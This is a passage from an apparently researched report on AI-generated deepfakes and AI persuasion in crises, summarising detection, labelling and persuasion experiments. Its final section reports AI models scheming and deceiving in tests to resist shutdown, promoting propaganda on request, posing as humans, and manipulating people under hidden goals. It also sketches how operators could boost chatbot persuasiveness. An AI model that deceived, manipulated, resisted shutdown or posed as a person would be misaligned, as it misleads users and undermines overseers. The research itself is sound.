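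Suppose two viewers each watch 100 fake clips and 100 real ones. The first labels 60 of the fakes and 20 of the real clips as fake. She is right about 60 fakes and 80 real clips, an accuracy of 70%. The second labels 80 of the fakes and 40 of the real clips as fake. He is right about 80 fakes and 60 real clips, so his accuracy is also 70%. He catches 20 more fakes only because he is readier to label any clip as fake, a tendency called response bias, and he also wrongly rejects 20 more real clips.

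Signal detection theory separates response bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart, which it calls sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into its distance from 50% on a bell curve, in standard deviations. The calculation is 0.25 − (−0.84) for the first viewer and 0.84 − (−0.25) for the second. Both viewers score about 1.1, whereas someone guessing would score zero.

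| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | 62% | 37% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature video | 57% | 36% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video | 60% | 23% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones, first experiment | 42% | 38% |
| Müller and Choong | Many kinds of artificial speech | 71% | 36% |

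In most of these studies, people rejected about a third of the genuine material. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study called fewer than half of all the clips AI-generated, which casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that viewers leaned towards assuming clips were artificial.

Müller and Choong compared their results with those from a 2021 version of the same game. Players' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything, rather than worse at hearing the flaws in artificial speech.

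Players had become more suspicious and also worse at telling real from fake, probably because the fakes had improved. Sensitivity, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% at the new rate of false alarms, but they caught 71%.

The real recordings had also changed. Some came from collections published after 2021 and may simply sound stranger. Lavan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 40 human recordings in two experiments. Listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the other voices were fairly obvious artificial ones, but only 62% when the others were clones. Each group had only 50 people, but the result fits Fallis's argument that better fakes make genuine recordings less informative.

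False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where fakes are usually less common than in experiments, which tend to use equal numbers of real and fake clips. Suppose that after an explosion only 100 of 1,000 clips are fake. The first viewer would catch 60 fakes and reject 180 real clips, so three-quarters of the clips she rejected would be real. The second would catch 80 fakes and reject 360 real clips. Her accuracy would rise to 78%, while his would fall to 62%. People who learn to distrust everything in an emergency may therefore end up worse informed than people who let some fakes through.

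### Without a warning, and with little time

Nearly all these participants knew that some of the material was artificial. They could also take their time. Xue's clips played in a loop, and Sarfraz and colleagues let people replay each clip as often as they liked.

People scrolling through their phones get no warning that a video may be fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested how much this matters with more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Without any warning, one group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four genuine clips and a deepfake. Afterwards, 34% of the first group and 33% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake made no measurable difference to what people reported.

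A third group watched the five clips that included the deepfake after being told that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked just the deepfake, close to the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random. Nearly half picked more than one clip, so the warning mainly seems to have made people doubt genuine videos. The experiment used only one deepfake, which was unusually good for its time, but making fakes of that quality no longer requires a visual effects artist.

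Experiments remove clues that people have in real life. Participants usually saw a clip without its date, the account that posted it or other reports of the event. In real life, someone who lives nearby may also be able to see whether the event happened. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users help one another judge whether a picture or video is genuine. Such discussion could correct individual mistakes, but in a crisis the clip may spread widely before the forum agrees.

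Many people also misjudge their own ability. In Xue's experiment, the weakest quarter of participants expected to classify 59% of the clips correctly but achieved 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and achieved 82%. These errors largely cancelled out, so the average expectation across all participants, 62%, almost exactly matched their average score.

This could affect what people share. Participants who were more certain than their accuracy justified said they were more willing to share videos, particularly those they believed to be real. Xue and colleagues measured only people's stated willingness to share harmless clips, and the link is a correlation. Still, the finding suggests that the people most likely to share a convincing fake may not be those who have thought hardest about whether it is real.

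### Video against text

Even a viewer who thinks a fake video is real may be no more influenced by it than by a written claim. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared the two formats in a study of 7,609 Americans. For each persuasive message, participants watched a video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they had watched the video. Video had a much smaller advantage over text in changing attitudes and intended behaviour.

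The distinction matters in an emergency because someone deciding whether to leave home mostly needs to know whether an explosion happened. Video has a clearer advantage in convincing people that an event happened than in changing what they think of a candidate, which is usually the aim of a political campaign. However, the experiment used political messages, and nobody had to act on them immediately.

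Video can also affect people through emotion. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Stronger emotions might make people act faster, but they are not evidence that behaviour changed.

Text has an advantage for deceivers because it contains fewer clues than audio or video. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked 2,215 people to distinguish real political speeches from invented ones. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), the participants did worse with a transcript than when they could hear the speaker. The fakes were harder to recognise when text-to-speech software produced the voice than when a voice actor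 recorded it, so video's disadvantage for deceivers may shrink as artificial voices improve.

### What a warning label can undo

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. This will protect viewers only if they disregard videos they know are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that many viewers are still influenced by a video they know is fake.

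In two of their experiments, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a local official admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with zero meaning it was impossible to say. A comparison group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

In the second experiment, participants who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who had first read that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and the comparison group, who had not heard the official confess, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed about three-fifths of the video's effect, but participants who received it still thought the official more likely to be guilty than the comparison group did, even if they said they believed the warning.

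Some of the remaining effect may come from the experiment's set-up. The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a hint about the story rather than as evidence. This is less likely with a labelled video of a real event, where viewers have no story to fill in. But the experiment also tested the label under ideal conditions, since everyone read it before watching. In a crisis, many people will have seen and forwarded the video before anyone labels it.

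### Doubt about genuine recordings

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read made-up responses from the politicians, some of which dismissed the story as misinformation. These false denials raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal. They had little effect when participants had seen it on video, and they did not lower general trust in the media.

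That is good evidence for a liar's dividend, but not for the version people most often fear, in which a politician escapes the consequences of a genuine video. But the experiments predate Sora 2 and Veo 3, and a denial may work better now that viewers know how easy such videos are to fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky came close to testing this when they told some participants that a genuine video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, the average guilt rating for the real confession was 1.29 with the false label and 2.18 with no label. In a third experiment, where a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, the averages were 1.56 and 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance. The false claim came from the researchers, whom participants had little reason to distrust, so a politician caught on film would find it harder to convince them.

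General warnings can reduce trust in true material even when nobody lies about it. In the bribery experiment, participants who read only that deepfakes exist gave the real confession an average rating of 1.49, compared with 2.18 without the warning. The warning lowered the rating for the deepfake about twice as much, so it had some use. But it made no clear difference to whether participants thought either video was a deepfake.

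Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which a general warning increased disbelief in videos, whether real or fake. They also cite research on news headlines in which general warnings reduced trust in both true and false stories, while specific warnings did less damage. An official who warns the public about fakes in general may therefore make people doubt real footage of a danger. Identifying the specific fake video should reduce trust less.

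### What people say about their trust

Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) includes a YouGov poll of British adults from the end of March 2026. In the poll, 80% were concerned about political misinformation, and only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. 8% trusted social media platforms to provide accurate information, compared with 20% who trusted AI tools.

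The experiments suggest that such modesty about spotting fakes is reasonable, but the poll's findings about harm need more caution. Among people who were concerned about misinformation, 48% said it had affected their trust in political institutions, and 27% said it had affected how likely they were to vote. The question covered only the 80% of adults who were concerned, so the first figure amounts to about 38% of all adults, not nearly half the public as Gulf Today (2026) reported.

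More importantly, these are people's own explanations of their attitudes. The poll did not check whether they voted, and it had no comparison group of people who had seen less misinformation. The questions also covered all kinds of political misinformation, most of which can be made without AI. The public was worried about fakes before today's AI generators existed. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said that made-up or altered images and videos caused a great deal of confusion about current events.

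Measurements of behaviour are less uniform. Players in Müller and Choong's study rejected 36% of genuine recordings, which shows real distrust, but they were playing a game about spotting fakes. Some doubt appears even without that prompt. In the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, a third of the people who watched only genuine clips reported something odd. However, a vague sense that something is odd may not stop people from believing a video or acting on it.

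### Whether software can do better

Software might recognise fakes when people cannot. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the game, and it classified 94.5% of the recordings correctly. They trained it partly on public data and tested it on clips from public collections, and they warn that detectors often fail on speech from systems they were not trained on.

Even at that accuracy, false alarms would be a problem if fakes were rare. Suppose one clip in 100 is fake, and a detector misclassifies 5% of real clips and 5% of fakes. It would wrongly flag about five real clips for every fake it caught.

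Detectors did far worse on the crisis videos that Liang and colleagues assembled. Their main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests. On the crisis clips, the seven detectors' average score for each video generator was between 44% and 57%.

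The videos that fooled people were also hard for software to detect. Liang and colleagues picked out 633 fakes that five reviewers in a row had judged real. The seven detectors, set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine clips, caught an average of 4.4% of these fakes. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than guessing, at about 55% accuracy.

A specialised detector called Skyra reached about 75% accuracy on the same fakes and the real clips they came from. But much of its success depended on timestamps supplied with the frames, and its accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers replaced these with plain frame numbers. It had apparently learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut, though they are weak evidence of whether the pictures are real.

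Sharing makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues simulated how a video changes as it circulates on social media. Five versions of specialised detectors caught an average of 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after them. The second figure is more relevant than a score on clean files to someone who receives a clip in a family chat during an emergency, because they are likely to have a copy of a copy. Newsrooms can sometimes obtain the original file, in which case a detector may still be useful alongside other checks.

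Provenance data lets people check where a file came from instead of guessing from the pictures. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or AI generator attaches a signed record of the file's source and any edits. Changing the record breaks the signature. Some generators also hide a watermark in the content itself, as Veo 3 does with Google's SynthID.

An attached record is easy to lose because a screenshot does not carry it and a platform may discard it when processing an upload. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description that they had to open. Full Fact wants the law to require large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI content consistently.

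Such a law would not stop a deceiver from running an open model and attaching no record. A missing record also does not show that a video is fake, as long as most genuine phone footage lacks one too. Provenance is more useful for proving that something is real. For example, a police force could sign its footage of a cordon, and a news agency could show when and where its reporter filmed a fire.

Provenance records could also help against the misleading use of genuine information, which Full Fact found is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today. If someone posted old footage of a real explosion as new, a perfect AI detector would correctly classify it as real. A provenance record with the original date would show that the caption was false, provided the platform had kept the record and the viewer checked it.

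## Experiments on how far AI changes people's beliefs

An influence operation can also change minds with written arguments, without fake recordings. Researchers have tested how well AI does this in randomised experiments with more than 100,000 people. A single AI-written message moves opinion on a political issue by about 6 points out of 100 on average, and a conversation moves it by 9 to 13. Most of this effect fades within months. The average effect across everyone the operator tries to reach is also just a fraction of a point, because very few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot.

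### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually ask participants how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement. The control group does neither, or talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end should come from the treatment.

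Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 52. The persuasive effect is 8 points, because the control group moved 2 points without any persuasion. An 8-point effect could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 80 points. In studies that report the share of people who agree, it means that eight more people in every hundred agree.

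Some researchers question participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains. Asking people how persuasive they found a message is a poor substitute for measuring whether their attitudes changed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings rarely match real changes in attitude, although OpenAI relied mainly on them to assess its o1 model.

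### Single messages

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring AI uplift directly in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda.

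GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists'. A person could close most of the gap by discarding the two articles out of 18 that didn't make the intended point. With better instructions and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, about 5 points higher than with the original propaganda. But the best articles were chosen by their scores in the same survey, so luck inflates that figure. A real propagandist would have to choose without knowing the scores.

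These effects are large, probably because few participants had firm views on such obscure claims. Opinions on familiar policies move less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, showed Americans a message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten policies. Researchers or one of 24 models had written each message. The experiment had 25,982 participants, including a control group. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that single AI messages shifted views, even on an assault weapons ban.

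Larger models were more persuasive, but only up to a point. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading commercial models of 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model that was probably at least 40 times smaller. Small models seemed less persuasive mainly when they wrote incoherently or strayed from the topic. Once a model can argue clearly for the intended side, extra size adds little, so a propagandist who wants short posts can use a modest open model and give up little persuasiveness.

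Tailoring each message to its reader has also increased persuasion less than many people feared. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) gave GPT-4 personal data about each participant, but the tailored messages were not measurably more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion.

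Salvi and colleagues seem to contradict this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where 900 people debated GPT-4 or a human. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 81% compared with a human who had none. That comparison changes both the persuader and the data, so it cannot show how much the data contributed. These studies mostly target people by fitting arguments to their age, politics or existing views. Knowing which street a person lives on might matter more during an emergency, because a rumour about that street is more urgent to them.

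### Conversations

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a gain of about 3 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

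The researchers varied the instructions to see which kind of argument worked best. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling it only to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction to persuade. Personalisation added only 0.4 points.

Extra training helped more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest computing power could run such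 a system, but it would be harder to obtain tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of opinion. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, withholds most transcripts from its later persuasion experiments partly for this reason.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by about 16 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not change people's views any more. A model that has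 to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a chatbot argue to voters for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025. A few rounds of conversation changed preferences more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the change lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the study. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, models that backed the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025).

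Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A covert operator would hide this, but hiding it might make little difference. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and both had the same effect on opinions about tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Posing as a human might still matter when a claim depends on the speaker having been somewhere, such as when an AI poses as a nurse at the hospital it describes.

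Researchers have tested speech less than text. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. That fits the text experiments, in which evidence persuaded people more than psychological techniques did.

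### AI against human persuaders

To estimate uplift, or how much more AI changes beliefs than a human does, researchers need a group that hears from a human as well as a control group. Chen's chatbot, which ran on a 2024 model, did no better than a three-minute video of a teacher. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later found that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts.

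Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. None of them was reliably more persuasive than the AI. A further eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

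| Comparison | Effect of humans | Effect of AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original propaganda and GPT-3 articles (Goldstein and colleagues) | 23.0 | 19.1 | −3.9 |
| Three-minute video and chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | About 13 | About 13 | None detected |
| Elite debaters and AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 8.3 | 12.9 | +4.6 |
| Coached debaters and AI limited to human speed and length (same study) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
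| Professional fundraisers and AI, pence donated out of £1 (same study) | 6.6 | 21.3 | +14.7 |

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it gave. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

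That limits what AI could add to a covert operation. An account posing as a frightened resident cannot plausibly answer every question instantly with 300 words of statistics, so it would lose most of AI's advantage over an expert. It could still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts, so the uplift would come from the number of competent persuaders rather than the skill of each.

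The effects were also short-lived. When the researchers questioned participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI about the charity donated no more of it than others did.

AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between how far AI changed attitudes and how far it changed behaviour, so one can't be inferred from the other. Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a £1 bonus, which the study also tested, takes little money, so neither result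 shows that AI could get someone to leave home or join a riot.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Most of these experiments are about policies on which reasonable people disagree, but an influence operation in a crisis is more likely to promote a false claim about what happened. If people can tell good evidence from bad, it should be easier to use AI to correct such claims than to spread them.

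In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talk to a chatbot that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, or 22% of its starting level, similar to the effect of the debunking chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested in 2024. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The design had no control group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

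The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and effectively. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments more highly when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. In a later experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. More than 80% of the claims Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made for the theories were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude raised belief the most, by 23 points. So a model can be persuasive without most of its claims being false, which makes fact-checking harder.

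Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. It was more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points in the first experiment, compared with 7% for promotion. It also had a much larger effect on what people said they would share. After debunking, the proportion of participants willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 points, while promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9, an increase that could be due to chance. These were mock posts, but the result suggests that some people who come to believe a rumour still hesitate to repeat it under their own names, though an operator could spread it through fake accounts without their help.

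Safeguards can also favor debunking over promotion. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion to 4.6 points and left debunking almost as strong as before. When instructed to mislead, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, lowering belief by 14 points. But operators can choose their model, and they need only one that follows such instructions.

In the experiment, a chatbot's rebuttal of the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. However, the experiment met three conditions that did not hold in Southport: the correction came minutes after the lie, the researchers admitted that they had misled the participant, and enough was known about these old theories to refute them.

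In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested debunking when facts were scarce. They recruited Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments began three days after the first event and six days after the second. Talking to a debunking chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a control group, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts.

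Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often urged people to wait, asked what would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. It did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was little official explanation to trust. Even so, the result is encouraging for anyone trying to calm a rumour before the facts are known. The effect was smaller than the 12 points for older theories, though the participants and methods differed too much for an exact comparison.

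For good ethical reasons, the experiments after the shootings did not test a chatbot that spread rumours. When facts are still missing, a liar can invent them, while an honest debunker can only say that nobody knows yet. Experiments on old theories, which found truth and falsehood almost equally persuasive, may therefore understate the liar's advantage in the first hours after an event.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

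Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI on people who, unlike the participants in these laboratory experiments, had not agreed to take part in research. The team used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison, in a note on the *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says the team posted AI comments from dozens of accounts after a human had reviewed each one. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards.

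The study was unethical because users could not refuse to take part or withdraw, and believed they were debating people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study.

Forum users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. This is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they aren't warned that they are talking to a machine.

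The number does not measure a persuasive effect, though. Some of the 137 people might have changed their minds anyway, because other users were making the same case. A fair comparison would require knowing how many deltas human comments would have earned on the same posts. People may also award a delta for one good point when their overall opinion has hardly changed, and a delta does not show whether any change lasted. Above all, everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counter-arguments, so they may be unusually open to them.

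Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports do not show whether the conversations change how people vote. A campaign could gather better field evidence by having AI message a random half of its list and comparing how the two halves vote.

### From the laboratory to a crisis

Laboratory experiments pay people to give a persuader several minutes of attention. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention a chatbot gets outside one. They placed an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 went on to make at least two statements. In the laboratory, a conversation had raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by 5 after five weeks. If it worked equally well on these 73 people,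 then:

average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk

0.88% × 13 points ≈ 0.11 points immediately

0.88% × 5 points ≈ 0.04 points after five weeks

For every 10,000 people who saw the advert, 88 would talk to the chatbot, 11 would change their minds and 4 would still hold the new view five weeks later. Even these figures are probably too high, because the typical laboratory participant made four statements rather than two.

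Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in the real world as in the laboratory, while video adverts would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, video adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

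Limited attention, which Simon, Altay and Mercier stressed when arguing against alarm, is therefore an obstacle for chatbots too. Tappin makes a similar point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Nyhan and colleagues predict in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. AI conversations seem a weak way to change opinion across a country in normal times.

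Opposing voices should shrink the effect further. Laboratory participants usually hear one speaker, and nobody tells them that the speaker is wrong or dishonest. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Outside the laboratory, relatives, journalists and rival accounts can all raise that suspicion. A swarm might instead strengthen the effect by surrounding someone with apparent agreement, but an experiment with a single chatbot cannot measure that.

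AI could be more persuasive during a crisis than these calculations suggest. People are already looking for information, so an operator does not have to pay them to start a conversation. They also have few firm beliefs about an event that happened an hour ago. Goldstein's articles moved agreement with obscure factual claims by about 20 points, far more than one might expect for a familiar policy, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue. It also matters less if the effect fades, because people can take to the streets over a belief they hold for only one evening.

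Suppose 10,000 residents see an account that claims to be at the scene of an attack, and a fifth of them (an invented figure) message it to ask what happened. If its answers raise belief in a false claim by 19 percentage points, as the GPT-3 articles did, 380 more people will believe the claim. That is more than 30 times the 11 people in the advert example, because many more residents start a conversation.

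How much of that would be AI uplift depends on what a human hoaxer could have done without AI. One person working at the debaters' pace would need more than 300 hours to write six replies to each of 2,000 people, whereas AI agents could write them all that evening. But the private conversations would have added nothing if a single public post would have convinced the same 380 residents. They would matter most with people who ask hard questions before they act, such as a reporter deciding whether to publish a name or an official deciding whether to order an evacuation.

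## Tests of whether AI models can and will deceive people

An AI-run account can pose as a witness to an attack and answer a reporter's questions only if its model is both able and willing to deceive. In tests, leading models have passed as human in five-minute chats and changed people's decisions while hiding their aim. Models differ far more in their willingness to deceive. When researchers asked 17 models to promote claims from state propaganda, the rate at which they did so ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the model.

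### Three kinds of deception

A model can write a falsehood at a user's request, keep up a false identity or story while someone questions it, or deceive on its own initiative, for example by misleading its user about what it has done.

Influence operations need falsehoods for posts and articles, and false identities for conversations. Evidence that models deceive on their own initiative is weaker evidence about these operations, because an operator who wants a lie can ask for one. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) notes that some models have schemed and deceived in test scenarios to achieve their goals. A model that deceived its own operator would be a poor propaganda tool, but it could still make a campaign more harmful than the operator intended. For instance, an agent told to attract replies might start inventing reports of hospital closures.

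### Passing as a person

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge talk to both at the same time for five minutes. Judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time. They mistook Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with the same instructions, for the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. The rate for GPT-4o, the baseline, was 21%, about the same as for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

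The instructions a model is given can greatly affect how often it passes as human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human 50% of the time with the best set of instructions and 6% with the worst. They recognised real people as human 66% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because judges in 2025 had to choose between a person and a machine.

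The judges in Jones and Bergen's test knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine. Someone who messages an apparent witness after an explosion has no such warning, so a model might pass as human more easily. But the test required the model only to seem human, while a hoaxer also needs a story that holds up when checked. A reporter can ask a supposed nurse which ward she works on and then phone the hospital. The five-minute conversations also could not show whether a model would tell the fiftieth caller the same story as the first.

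Social deduction games test whether a player can defend a false story. In Werewolf, a few players have secret hostile roles, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. A model that survives several rounds has kept its story plausible under direct accusation. But the rules allow lying, everyone expects it, and nobody can check a claim against the outside world. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) argue more generally that tests built on games and simulated attacks reveal little about real harm, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view.

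### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treat deception as one form of it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two fictional investment funds or chose between two fictional food supplements. One group then read cards that favoured one option. A second group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of promoting an option but was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. A third group talked to an AI that was explicitly instructed to use manipulative techniques. Everyone then answered the original question again.

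The table covers people who initially leaned away from the promoted option, and gives the share who ended up on its side.

| Subject | Read one-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to something like a leaflet. This comes closer to measuring AI uplift than a comparison with no message would, though no group talked to a human persuader. Some changes may have been small, since moving from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counted as changing sides.

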